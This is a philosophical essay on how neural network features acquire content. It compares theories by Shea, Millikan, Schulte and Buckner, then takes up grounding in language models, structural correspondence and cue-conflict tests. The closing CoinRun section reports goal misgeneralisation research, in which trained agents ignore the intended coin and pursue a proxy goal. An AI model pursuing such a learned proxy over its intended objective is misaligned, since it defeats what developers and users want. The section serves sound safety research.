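*Representation in Cognitive Science* (Shea, 2018) develops a theory in which an individual's learning can create functions, regardless of its evolutionary history. In Shea's example, a child claps, a parent smiles, and the child learns to clap in the right circumstances. Making the parent smile becomes a function of the child's clapping.

Shea calls the relevant kind of function a task function. For an outcome to be a system's task function, the system must produce it robustly, across a range of inputs and despite disturbances. The system's history must also explain why it tends to produce that outcome. This history can involve natural selection, learning from feedback or, in organisms, the outcome's contribution to keeping the individual alive. Deliberate design can also supply a task function, but Shea sets design aside when he explains where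 content ultimately comes from, because design depends on the designer's own thoughts.

He illustrates the theory with a machine that moves along a line to a charging point. Suppose the charging point is at position 10. An internal register r tracks the machine's position, and the machine subtracts r from 10 to find the remaining distance. At position 4 the result is 6, so the wheels keep turning, and at position 10 it is 0, so they stop. If a fault makes r read 3 too high, the machine stops at position 7 and fails to recharge. We can explain its usual success by saying that r represents its position correctly, and this failure by saying that r misrepresents it. Stopping at 7 counts as a failure because reaching position 10 kept the machine running in the past.

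A state's content, in cases like this, comes from the correlation that explains how the system performs its task functions. The correlation must hold throughout some region for a single reason. Shea imagines a shade of green that is a sign of dangerous bacteria in meat and, by coincidence, a sign of a toxin in leaves. Someone who learned to avoid it in meat and then avoids it in leaves is right by accident. (Shea also allows content to come from a match in structure between representations and the world.)

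On this theory, if A learned to estimate the light's direction, its feature represents shadows, because the feature's correlation with shadows explains A's success. The feature correlates even better with dark lines on a wall, but dark lines help A only because most of them are shadows. This partly answers Farkas's worry that every property the training examples shared would become part of the content. Even if overhead cables cast most of the shadows in A's training examples, the feature would not represent cable shadows specifically, since the shadow of a thin branch would indicate the light's direction just as well. Similarly, if B learned to estimate damage, its feature represents cracks.

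Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, applies ideas from the philosophy of cognitive science to language models and observes that task functions are easier to specify for neural networks than for organisms, because training optimises an explicit objective. But modern models go through several training stages with different objectives, and it is unclear whether learning from examples in a prompt should count as another stage. The source of the feedback also matters. If the people who labelled A's photographs saw only the photographs, their labels may reflect how the lines look more than what caused them.

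*What really lives in the swamp* examines a well-known objection to theories that base representation on a history of selection. In the thought experiment behind the objection, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance creates a perfect copy of the philosopher Donald Davidson. This Swampman would answer questions thoughtfully, so he seems to have representations, but he has no history of selection. According to the objection, representation therefore does not require such a history.

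Shea accepts that Swampman has no contents at first, at least in the simple subpersonal systems that his theory covers. He tries to make this plausible with an example of two swamp monkeys, one that reaches for grapes accurately and one that always reaches 15 degrees to the right of them. When they are created, there is no standard by which the first monkey succeeds and the second fails. Once accurate reaching has fed the first monkey and learning has reinforced the habit, there is a standard for success. On older theories that rely on evolution alone, such a creature would have no contents even after a lifetime of learning.

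The equivalent for networks is a file of random numbers that happens to match A's weights exactly. On Shea's theory, a network with these weights has no contents of its own when someone first runs it. It can't gain them by surviving, because it isn't an organism, and it doesn't gain them by learning unless someone trains it. An ordinary copy of A, by contrast, has its weights because of A's training, so it can plausibly inherit A's functions.

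### Constancy mechanisms

Other philosophers look for distal content in the way a perceptual system handles changes in its input. A tennis ball seems to stay roughly the same size as it flies towards you, although its image on your retina grows. White paper looks white in both sunlight and dim rooms. The mechanisms responsible are called constancy mechanisms, and Burge's work made them prominent in philosophy.

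Schulte adds three conditions to a theory like Neander's. First, a constancy mechanism must produce the state, so that many different patterns on the retina lead to the same state. This rules out any single pattern as the state's content, but not a long list of patterns joined by "or". Second, to exclude such lists, the content must be the most natural of the state's normal causes, meaning the least disjunctive one. Third, if several causes are equally natural, the content is the most immediate of them, which for the toad gives "red speck" and not "potassium-rich snack".

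To see what this requires of A, suppose a line 4 millimetres wide covers 8 pixels when the camera is one metre away and 2 pixels when it is four metres away. A line 1 millimetre wide also covers 2 pixels from one metre. A feature with size constancy would respond to the wider line from both distances but not to the narrower one, perhaps by using the size of the bricks as a guide to distance, so no single width in pixels would describe what it responds to. Researchers could test this by varying distance, exposure and camera angle separately from the line.

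Even if A's feature passed, it would still respond the same way to shadows and cracks. Schulte's preference for the more immediate cause then favours "dark line on a wall" for both networks. If the feature failed and responded only to lines 2 pixels wide, this approach would give no reason to assign it distal content.

Garson makes three criticisms of Schulte. Constancy mechanisms are only one way for many inputs to lead to a single state, and Schulte's argument for them equally supports Dretske's broader idea, which also covers the rat that both sees and hears a snake. Garson considers the naturalness condition ad hoc because it excludes disjunctive contents by stipulation, whereas Dretske points to a fact about animals that can learn new signs. He also argues that the third condition addresses a different problem, because the red speck and the potassium are both in front of the toad, and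 choosing between them doesn't explain why the toad's state represents anything distal.

Schulte can answer the first criticism by saying that he meant to explain only perceptual representations. Garson anticipates this reply and says the dispute may then depend on how much one values a general theory. For an image network with one camera, Schulte's narrower proposal is easier to test, but Garson's other two criticisms remain.

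### Later correction

Buckner bases a representation's content on what the system would learn to do better, rather than on what it learned in the past. His theory concerns systems that predict their inputs, compare the predictions with what arrives, and revise their representations when the two differ. A representation's content is whatever these revisions reliably tend to make it a better indicator of. An animal that treats a wax fruit as an apple misrepresents it if the animal can discover the error and would become better at recognising apples as a result.

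Suppose that A is trained to predict the next frames in video of its walls. Shadows move during the day and cracks don't. If A predicts that a crack will move, the error could gradually train A to use other cues, such as soft edges, to tell the two apart. If these corrections made the line feature respond more selectively to shadows, then its content would be "shadow" on Buckner's theory, and its earlier responses to cracks would be errors. If no available cue could separate shadows from cracks, or if a different feature came to separate them, the line feature's content would stay broader than "shadow".

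Buckner intends the theory for whole agents that can detect their own mistakes. He allows simpler kinds of content for simpler systems, so a feature without forward-looking content might still have content of another kind. A frozen network can't revise anything. Engineers might retrain it later, but that would reflect their plans more than the network's own ability to correct itself.

Shea rejects accounts that derive functions from future survival or reproduction, because too many outcomes would help in some circumstances, and because a future benefit can't explain why a system behaves as it does now. Buckner ties content to the most likely stable future to narrow the possibilities. But A's most likely future may depend on whether its owners next want to know about light or damage.

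### A's copy on B's walls

The accounts differ most clearly over a copy of A with frozen weights and its camera pointed at B's walls. The table covers the case where A learned to estimate the direction of the light and B learned to estimate damage, with measurements taken at the walls as feedback.

| Account | What to examine | A and B on their own walls | A's copy, active on a crack in B's wall |
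|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske, strict indication | What always accompanied the feature in training | Same: dark line, on the wall or in the pixels | Right |
| Millikan | What later layers needed the feature to match for the loss to fall | Shadow for A, crack for B | Wrong |
| Neander | What training shaped the earlier layers to respond to | Probably the same: dark line on a wall | Probably right |
| Shea | Which correlation explains success at the learned task | Shadow for A, crack for B | Wrong |
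| Schulte | What stays constant while the pixels vary | Same: dark line on a wall, if the feature has constancy | Right |
| Buckner | What self-correction would make the feature track better | Shadow and crack, if correction can separate them | No forward-looking content while frozen |

On Millikan's and Shea's theories, A's representation is wrong because of how A was trained. Training connected the feature to the light estimate in a region where most lines were shadows, and that connection now causes errors in the later layers. Harding lists a shift in the inputs as one way incorrect representations can arise without any malfunction in the earlier layers. She adds that theorists with a view like Neander's will usually deny that an uncooperative environment produces misrepresentation.

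The way people use the copy could add another standard for whether its responses are correct. Shea mentions a glow worm that someone uses as a switch to turn on the heating when it gets dark. The worm then has a task function by design, which may conflict with its evolved ones. If engineers use A's copy to find cracks, its response to a crack is correct by their standard, even though it is a mistake by the standard set in training.

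Under Shea's theory, if the copy starts learning again, its functions can change gradually as new feedback shapes it. Whether the feature comes to represent cracks would depend on that feedback, not on the new walls alone. If the feedback still rewarded accurate estimates of the light, the copy might learn to ignore most lines on B's walls, and shadows would still explain why any remaining response was useful. If the feedback were about damage, the feature would shift towards representing cracks.

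### Harding's working test

Researchers can use Harding's three conditions even though philosophers don't yet agree on what representation is. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform a task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. Harding offers these conditions as components that different theories can share, not as a complete definition.

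A researcher tests for information by training a probe and checking it on new examples. The test concerns the mutual information I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h), where H(Z) is the uncertainty about property Z before we see the activations h, and H(Z|h) is the uncertainty afterwards. Suppose half of A's photographs show a single thin dark line and half show a bare wall. A's feature then carries 1 bit of information about whether there is a line and about 0.93 bits about whether there is a shadow. If we use only the photographs with lines, the feature carries no information about whether the line is a shadow or a crack, because it responds equally to both. Whether the feature meets the first condition for "shadow" therefore depends on which photographs the researcher includes.

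To test whether a network uses information about a property, a researcher alters the activations so that every plausible probe becomes less certain about the property, changing as little else as possible, and checks whether the network does worse at its task. Harding recognises how hard it is to change nothing else. In "The man with the children waves at us", the same activations may carry information about which nouns are plural and about the sentence's grammatical structure, so removing one could damage the other. Removing A's line feature would remove the information about both shadows and lines. If A then estimated the light less accurately, this would show that A uses the feature, but not which description of the feature is correct.

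Harding tests whether a representation can be wrong by looking for cases where the activations lead the later layers to treat an input as having a property it lacks. In one of her examples, a language model classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. She proposes interventions that change which property the later layers act on. A researcher could suppress A's line feature on a photograph of a crack and see whether A's estimate of the light improves. If it does, A was treating the crack as a shadow. But the feature may still have correctly represented a dark line, which the later layers wrongly treated as a shadow.

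*Representation in large language models* accepts conditions close to Harding's first two but rejects the third. It argues that representation and misrepresentation alone explain nothing, so a test for representation doesn't need to include misrepresentation. It also argues that a general account should not make representation relative to a task, though it accepts this for Harding's practical purposes. Naming the task is useful when comparing A and B, because the verdicts in the table depend on the task.

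### Mistakes as bad predictions

A commenter on the dialogue rejects the appeal to history. In his view, a horse neuron's response to a cow at night is mistaken if and only if it causes bad predictions, for instance about what a flashlight would reveal. An observer who confidently expects a horse and then sees a cow was wrong. But if the observer gives equal chances to brown fur and black-and-white spots, "horse or cow at night" may describe the neuron accurately. The commenter wants a standard that also applies to distinctions that never mattered to anyone's evolution, such as the one between a star and a comet.

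This proposal lets us measure A's mistakes. Suppose A outputs the probability that a line is a shadow, and the loss is the squared difference between this probability and the truth, which is 1 for a shadow and 0 for a crack. If A can't tell the two apart, its best output for every line is 0.98. The average loss on its own walls is then 0.98 × 0.02² + 0.02 × 0.98² = 0.0196. No other constant output would do better, although this one is badly wrong for each crack. On B's walls, the same output gives an average loss of 0.02 × 0.02² + 0.98 × 0.98² = 0.9412, which is 48 times as high. An output of 0.02 would reduce the loss there to 0.0196. By this standard, A's frozen copy makes systematically bad predictions on B's walls, and we can tell this without knowing its history.

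But the proposal requires knowing what the predictions are about. A's output of 0.98 is about shadows because the training labels were. For an internal feature, a researcher has to trace its effects to an output whose meaning is already known. If a network only fills in missing pixels, its predictions can only be wrong about pixels, unless someone argues that it represents the wall in order to predict them. Steve raises the same problem for language models. We call the sentence "the earth is flat" false when a model produces it, but it may still be a good prediction of the next words.

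## Whether features of text-trained models are about words or the world

The world affects the features of a text-trained network through what people write. A language model's inputs are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A feature that responds to the names of northern cities could represent something about the text (proximal content), such as which words tend to appear near those names, or something about the cities themselves (distal content).

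In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Llama 2 and Pythia language models the names of places and events, and used linear probes to read coordinates and dates from the models' activations. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, reports that along certain directions in these activations, the activity for an event fell between the activity for earlier and later events, and that places showed a similar order in space.

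Suppose a language model has a latitude feature of this kind, which is more active for "Oslo" than for "Lyon" and more active for "Lyon" than for "Cairo". The model could learn this order without a map, because people tend to write about neighbouring places together. If newspapers mention city P with city Q in 80 articles, Q with R in 80, and P with R in only 20, we can guess that Q lies between P and R. We can't tell from these counts which end is north, but words like "snow" might indicate it.

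In *Language Encodes Geographical Information* (2009), Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan similarly used newspaper text to estimate the positions of the 50 largest cities in the United States. Their estimates correlated with the real latitudes and longitudes. Some geography can therefore be recovered from word statistics alone, though these may not explain everything a probe can read from a large language model. So finding a map in L's activations doesn't tell us whether L's feature is about cities or about words.

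### The octopus argument

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known argument for the sceptical answer in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), which concludes that a system with access only to the form of language can't learn what the language means. In their thought experiment, two English speakers on separate desert islands exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers one of the speakers itself. Its replies may look sensible, even though it has never connected the signal "coconut" with a coconut.

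They also expected the octopus to fail when asked something new, such as how to build a coconut catapult. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly, so they discuss a version of the argument in which the octopus is never detected. That version is harder to refute by experiment, because even a good reply wouldn't count against it.

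Bender and Koller asked about understanding, and they defined meaning as what speakers intend to communicate. L's latitude feature could be about latitude even if L understands nothing. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare such features to cells in the visual cortex, which may represent edges without understanding or knowing anything about them. The octopus example is still a problem for this weaker claim, because it is unclear how anything inside a system with access only to signals could be about coconuts.

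Giving the octopus eyes may not solve the problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a network trained to predict the next stretch of a recording of everything a person sees, hears, feels and does over a lifetime. This network would connect the word "coconut" with the sight and weight of coconuts. But it would still have learned only from a recording of someone else's contact with the world, as L learned only from other people's writing. The recording would contain much more information about coconuts than the writing, but Coelho Mollo and Millière consider this a difference of degree.

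Williams observes that the octopus argument is most persuasive if content about things can come only from causal or informational links to them. We can therefore reply that text does provide such links, or that content can also come from something else.

### Content from training history

Coelho Mollo and Millière take the first approach. They ask whether a language model's vectors can be about things in the world regardless of how people interpret them. They answer using two requirements from the theories of selected function discussed earlier. A state must carry information about what it represents, and training must have selected the state because it carries that information.

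They argue that the information reaches L through people. Writers visit cities, or learn about them from others, and this shapes what they write. Training on their text connects L to the cities indirectly. Human thought often relies on connections like this. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have heard or read about it.

Williams sees a difficulty here, because words often occur without the things they name. People write about absent, future and fictional coconuts, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. The difficulty is less serious for latitude, because Lyon stays in the same place wherever people write about it. L's feature can therefore carry information about Lyon's position, as long as enough writers describe that position accurately.

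The selection requirement is harder to meet. L's immediate function is to predict the next token, and whether it succeeds depends only on the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore look for a further function that L performs by predicting tokens. Their clearest case is post-training, the additional training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and people rank the answers by standards such as truthfulness and harmlessness. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these rankings. They then adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers higher.

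Suppose L is asked during post-training whether Oslo is north of Lyon. If L's latitude feature helps it answer correctly, and raters prefer correct answers, post-training will tend to preserve or strengthen the feature's influence on such answers. On this account, the feature acquires the function of carrying information about latitude. Because it has this function, the feature misrepresents Lyon's position if it is later too active for "Lyon" and L answers that Lyon is north of Oslo. The feature can keep its function even if L makes many such mistakes.

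Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that this selection is connected to the world only through the human raters. He argues that theories of selected function became credible by explaining organisms that had to feed and flee, and that they explain much less about systems selected for producing adequate language. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that L depends on people, but they distinguish how a state gets its content from whether it has any. A person who learned about uranium from a book also depends on other people for the content of their thoughts about it.

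Cojocariu's objection is strongest where raters are wrong. Rome is slightly farther north than New York, but if most raters believed the opposite and didn't check, post-training would reward L for giving the false answer. If this happened often, the best explanation of L's success would be that its feature matched the raters' beliefs about latitude. Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument is therefore more convincing for subjects where raters consult maps or other records than for subjects where they go by what sounds right.

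Post-training can't explain all the decoded maps, because the Pythia models had no post-training. For these models, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely on a more tentative argument about pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text. A model could memorise the sequences it sees, or it could learn the underlying facts that produced them, which often takes much less capacity. Suppose texts compare the latitudes of 1,000 cities, two at a time. A model could memorise all 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 comparisons, or it could learn 1,000 latitudes and work out every comparison from those. Training under limited capacity should therefore favour features that track latitude.

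Coelho Mollo and Millière's main evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a network trained only to predict moves in written records of Othello games. Researchers found directions in its activation space that encoded whether each square was empty, held the current player's piece or held the opponent's. When they changed a piece's encoded owner inside the network, it predicted moves that suited the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the directions have the function of tracking the board. They are more cautious about ordinary text, because Othello's fixed rules strictly determine which moves can appear in a record, and most writing has no comparable rules.

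They also suggest that examples in a prompt can temporarily give a model a task in which success depends on the world. For instance, a prompt might pair the names of several colours with their numerical codes and ask for the code of another colour. The model's weights don't change, so any content that depended on this task would last only as long as the prompt.

The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), maintains that language models can meet both requirements without images or bodies. In a later post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that what a model represents may not match human concepts, because its training differs so much from a human life. So even if L's feature is about the world, "latitude" could be the wrong label for it.

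### What word embeddings describe

Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* also starts from selected functions but reaches a different conclusion about a simpler system. It focuses on Word2Vec, an early and widely used method for producing embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that a network uses for words.

One version of Word2Vec learns to predict which words appear near a given word. It assigns a vector v to the given word and a vector u to each possible neighbour, and scores each pair by v·u. Training raises the scores of words that occur together and lowers the scores of randomly chosen pairs. Suppose "Oslo" has the vector v = (2, 1), and the possible neighbours "fjord" and "desert" have the vectors u = (1, 0) and u = (−1, 0). The scores are 2 and −2, so the network predicts that "fjord" is likely to appear near "Oslo" and "desert" is not.

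Mallory applies a theory like Millikan's, in which a representation's content depends on what its consumer needs. Here the consumer is the step that uses the vector for "Oslo" to predict neighbouring words. This step succeeds when the vector matches the contexts in which "Oslo" appears. The vector therefore represents facts about those contexts, not about the city. This resembles the earlier case of networks that fill in missing pixels.

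Mallory argues that embeddings are "pushmi-pullyu" representations, Millikan's term for representations that both describe something and direct a response to it. He also argues that transformations between embeddings correspond to transformations of what they represent. A well-known example comes from Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues, who found in 2013 that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gave roughly the vector for "queen". If Mallory is right about descriptive content, this transformation corresponds to a change in the contexts of words, although it is natural to read it as a change from a man to a woman.

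Mallory's conclusion doesn't directly contradict Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument about post-training, since he chose a method without fine-tuning. They disagree about what text prediction alone can achieve. Mallory also distinguishes the content of an embedding from the contents of its features. So even if an embedding for "Oslo" describes the contexts in which the word appears, what a latitude direction within it represents remains an open question.

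### Structural correspondence

Williams considers structural correspondence as another source of content, one that doesn't require each state to carry information about a particular thing. A subway map represents a network of stations partly because the connections between its dots match the connections between the stations. Two structures correspond if we can pair their parts so that a pattern of relations in one preserves a pattern of relations in the other, though the relations themselves can differ. In L, we pair the activations for each city's name with the city, and being farther along the latitude direction corresponds to being farther north.

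Such correspondences are easy to find. If L's feature has a different value for each of 20 cities, we can pair the city whose name activates it most with the oldest of any 20 people of different ages, and so on down both lists. The order will match perfectly, but nobody would conclude that L represents these people's ages. Gurnee and Tegmark couldn't choose the pairs, because the names determined which activations went with which places. A good match in their case is therefore less likely to be a coincidence.

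But the match could still be a side effect, because word statistics also correspond to geography, as the newspaper example showed. L might rely only on its correspondence with those statistics. The same doubt applies to other subjects, such as colour. In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found a modest but statistically significant match between how similar colours are and how similar a language model's activations are for the words for those colours. Williams points out that the model may only be using patterns in how people write about colours.

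For this reason, Williams requires that the system exploit the correspondence. The system's processing must be sensitive to the internal relations, and the correspondence must help explain the system's success at a task. Shea illustrates the need for sensitivity with the colours of neurons. Slight differences in hue might match something in the environment, but nothing in the brain responds to those differences, so they don't represent anything. The distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might also match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain uses the distances between its patterns of activity, their match with the asteroids doesn't help explain how the frog catches flies.

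A rat's place cells are a better candidate for exploited correspondence. Each cell is most active when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. In several models of how rats plan routes, the brain uses the connections between these cells to find a short path to a goal while the rat is standing still. The path works because the connections match the layout of the rat's surroundings.

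Jack Merullo and colleagues found some evidence of sensitivity in language models. They extracted a vector from a model as it went from "Poland" to "Warsaw" and added it to the activations for other countries. This pushed the model towards "Beijing" for China and "Mogadishu" for Somalia. Adding the vector had no effect in 37% of cases, and in many others it raised the capital's rank among possible answers without making it the model's answer. Williams takes this as a hint that some relations between activations matter to later processing, but each proposed relation needs its own test, since evidence about countries and capitals doesn't establish that L uses distances along its latitude direction.

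Whether the correspondence explains a model's success depends on the model's task. Williams supposes that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but hardly anyone has heard yet. A model that still answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds if its task is to predict the next word people would write. Like Coelho Mollo and Millière, Williams uses the model's training to decide which task it has. Pre-training rewards likely words even when they are false, while human feedback can penalise an answer for being false.

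A model that only predicts text could still have features about the world. To continue a passage by someone who knows little geography, for instance, it might represent the actual capital as an intermediate step and then predict the mistake this person would probably make. It might also go straight from one set of words to another.

Williams proposes an intervention to distinguish these possibilities. Researchers would adjust a layer's activations to match the real geography more closely, and separately adjust them to match the word statistics more closely. They would then compare how much each change improved the model's performance, which for a model that only predicts text means the accuracy of its predictions. The test requires cases where geography and word statistics differ. For example, "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", although Canberra is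 the capital.

Yida Chen and colleagues ran part of this test in 2023, using the language models DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They trained probes to read latitude and longitude from the activations, then moved the activations towards or away from the values the probes associated with a city's true coordinates. Moving them away made the models considerably worse at naming the country a city was in. Moving them closer helped only slightly, perhaps because the models were already near their best.

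These results suggest that the decoded positions matter to the models' answers. But Chen and colleagues scored the models on whether their answers were true. Both models had been trained only to predict text, so by Williams's standard they should have measured how likely the answers were as continuations of the text. They also didn't compare the effect they found with the effect of changing the match to word statistics, so the experiment doesn't show which correspondence the models exploit.

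### Reference through a language community

Another reply to the octopus argument is that reference comes entirely from outside the model. The philosopher Saul Kripke developed the view that a name refers to someone because of a chain of use that leads back to that person. A speaker who has picked up the name "Peano" can refer to the mathematician Giuseppe Peano even if all the speaker's beliefs about him are false.

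Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this tradition to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). They argue that the text a model receives has a history connecting it to things in the world, and that this history may be enough for the model's words to refer. If so, L's word "Lyon" can refer to Lyon because L learned it from texts by people who used it that way. Likewise, Bender and Koller's octopus could refer to coconuts, since it learned its signals from people talking about coconuts.

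Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue more broadly for externalism about AI systems in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). They want to free externalist theories from details that apply only to humans. They also warn that inspecting a system's internals may not reveal what its states or outputs mean. As in Twin Earth cases, two models with identical weights could use the same word to refer to different things because they learned it from different communities.

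This reply is harder to apply to features. Speakers passed the word "Lyon" on to L, but L's latitude direction formed during training and has no established use in any community. An activation that works much like a name inside L might inherit the name's reference. A direction that orders hundreds of cities is less like a name, so we would need a further theory to explain why it represents latitude.

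### When text and image features could share content

Suppose an image network, G, learns to estimate where photographs were taken, using the cameras' recorded locations as feedback. G develops a feature that is more active for photographs from farther north, perhaps because of the vegetation and the angle of the light. The accounts disagree about whether this feature could share content with L's latitude feature.

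| Account | Condition for shared content |
|---|---|
| Bender and Koller, extended to features | None while L learns only from the form of text |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Training selected both features for carrying information about latitude |
| Mallory, extended from embeddings to features | None if L's feature describes only the contexts of words |
| Williams | Both networks exploit a correspondence with the real positions of places |
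| Mandelkern and Linzen, extended to features | L's feature inherits reference from words, and another theory gives G's feature the same content |

On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, training on images doesn't automatically bring a feature closer to the world. CLIP learns to match images with captions, and they think it is unlikely to have content about the world because nothing in this training selects for representing the world accurately. If G had been trained the same way, L's feature might be about latitude after post-training even though G's was not.

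Even if both features are about latitude, L's concerns the latitude of a place that someone has named, while G's concerns the latitude of the place where someone took a photograph. If a photograph taken in Oslo had the caption "Oslo", both features would correctly indicate Oslo's latitude. If the caption were mistakenly "Cairo", L's feature could correctly indicate Cairo's latitude while G's correctly indicated Oslo's.

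*A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics* (Eichholtz, 2023) discusses Anders Søgaard's proposal to connect words with objects by matching a language model's vectors to an image model's. On Williams's account, a good match between L and G wouldn't show that they share content. If word statistics follow geography closely enough, L's activations could line up with G's even though L exploits only the statistics.

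## Separating what a feature represents from what accompanied it in training

To apply most theories of content, we need to know what a feature responds to, and we may not be able to determine that from the training data. So far we have stipulated that A's feature responds equally to shadows and cracks. But a researcher studying a real network starts with only a feature, some photographs that activate it, and several properties that those photographs share.

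*Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) discusses network dissection, which labels a neuron by matching the image regions that activate it with regions that belong to known concepts. The method's developers concluded that a network had learned to detect airplanes while learning to recognise airfields and hangars. Räz objects that one region can have several meanings, so the network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars where we see a plane. The method also chooses from a fixed list of concepts, so even the best label on the list may be wrong. Räz thinks synthetic images would help somewhat, presumably because a researcher can include shiny tubes that aren't planes.

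### Two features with nearly the same score

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 photographs from A's environment, of which 500 show a bare wall, 490 show a shadow and 10 show a crack. She wants to know whether a feature tracks all thin dark lines or only shadows. Used as a shadow detector, a feature that tracks all lines would be wrong only about the 10 cracks, so it would be 99% accurate. One that tracks only shadows would be 100% accurate. Without the bare walls, the figures would be 98% and 100%.

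A small sample could easily miss that difference. The probability that 50 lines from A's walls include no crack is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Labelling mistakes could also reverse the ranking. If the photographs' labellers called every line a shadow, the line-tracking feature would score 100% and the shadow-tracking one 99%.

Training may give the network little reason to separate the two properties. Suppose that 90% of shadows have soft edges in the photographs, but only 10% of cracks do. On A's walls, the probability that a hard-edged line is a shadow is still 0.98 × 0.1 / (0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9), or about 84%. A network that only has to name the likelier cause should therefore answer "shadow" for every line, and learning about edges wouldn't improve its answers. (A loss that also scored the network's confidence would reward it for using the edges.)

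### Designing a cue-conflict test

A cue-conflict test uses inputs in which two properties that occurred together in training occur separately. For A, the researcher can vary whether the wall has a shadow or a crack independently of whether a thin dark line is visible. She can hide the line by overexposing the wall. Other signs in the frame, such as a sunlit cable for a shadow or flaking plaster for a crack, still indicate the cause, and she includes the same signs when the line is visible.

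The table gives hypothetical average activations, on a scale from 0 to 1, for four features that she might find.

| What the feature responds to | Shadow, line visible | Shadow, no line | Crack, line visible | Crack, no line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of any kind | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Shadows, with or without a line | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Only lines that are shadows | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
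| Lines and shadows, each adding to the response | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

All four features respond equally to a visible shadow, and nearly all the lines in A's training photographs were visible shadows. She also needs to look at all four conditions separately. For the feature that responds only to visible shadows, making a line visible raises the average activation from 0.1 to 0.5, and so does replacing cracks with shadows. For the feature that adds the two influences together, each change raises the average from 0.3 to 0.7. The increase is 0.4 in every case, so the two features would look the same if she reported only the increases.

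A feature that responds to lines of any kind doesn't distinguish shadows from cracks, but on Shea's or Millikan's theory it could still have the content "shadow". If the activations instead match the row for shadows with or without a line, "shadow" becomes a much better label, but a feature that detects sunlit cables would produce the same numbers. To tell these apart, the researcher would need photographs of a sunlit cable whose shadow falls outside the frame, and perhaps further controls for other signs.

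Overexposed photographs also look unlike anything in A's training data, so the feature might stop responding because the picture is unfamiliar rather than because the line is missing. One check is to overexpose the photographs only slightly, so that the line remains visible, and see whether the feature still responds.

The strength of a network's response to a property can also be a poor guide to how much the output depends on that property. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two properties of a list of 32 zeros and ones: an easy one, the value of one entry, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks learned to report both perfectly on new lists. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy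 property explained over 50% of the variation in activity in the layer just before the output, and the hard one only about 5%. Training on the hard property first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. How common a property was in the training data also affected how strongly the networks represented it. So a layer of A might respond strongly to the presence of a line and only faintly to the difference between shadows and cracks, even if the output depends on both.

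### CoinRun

The best-known real case comes from CoinRun, a simple video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. The computer generates the levels at random, but the coin is always at the end, and collecting it earns the only reward. An agent therefore earns the same reward whether it heads for the coin or for the right-hand end.

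Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from cases where an agent stops behaving sensibly in a new environment. Since the agents remained competent, confusion about the new levels alone is unlikely to explain why they missed the coin.

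This behaviour still fitted both "move right" and "go to the end wall", so the team built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent kept going in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Agents of this kind have two outputs, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and in 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it. The actor's behaviour therefore fitted "move right" while the critic's estimates fitted "be at the wall", which shows that two outputs of one agent, trained on the same levels and the same reward, can come to depend on different things that accompanied the reward.

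In a maze experiment, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting those where the red line blocked its way. The training mazes gave no reason to prefer colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the network and the way it learned. Two networks with different designs could therefore learn to track different properties in the same environment.

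When Langosco and colleagues broke the link between the coin and its position by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents were much more likely to pursue it in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level during training was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. In another maze, where the agent had to find cheese, its habit of going to the top right corner was more persistent and continued until the cheese could appear in quite a large region around the corner during training.

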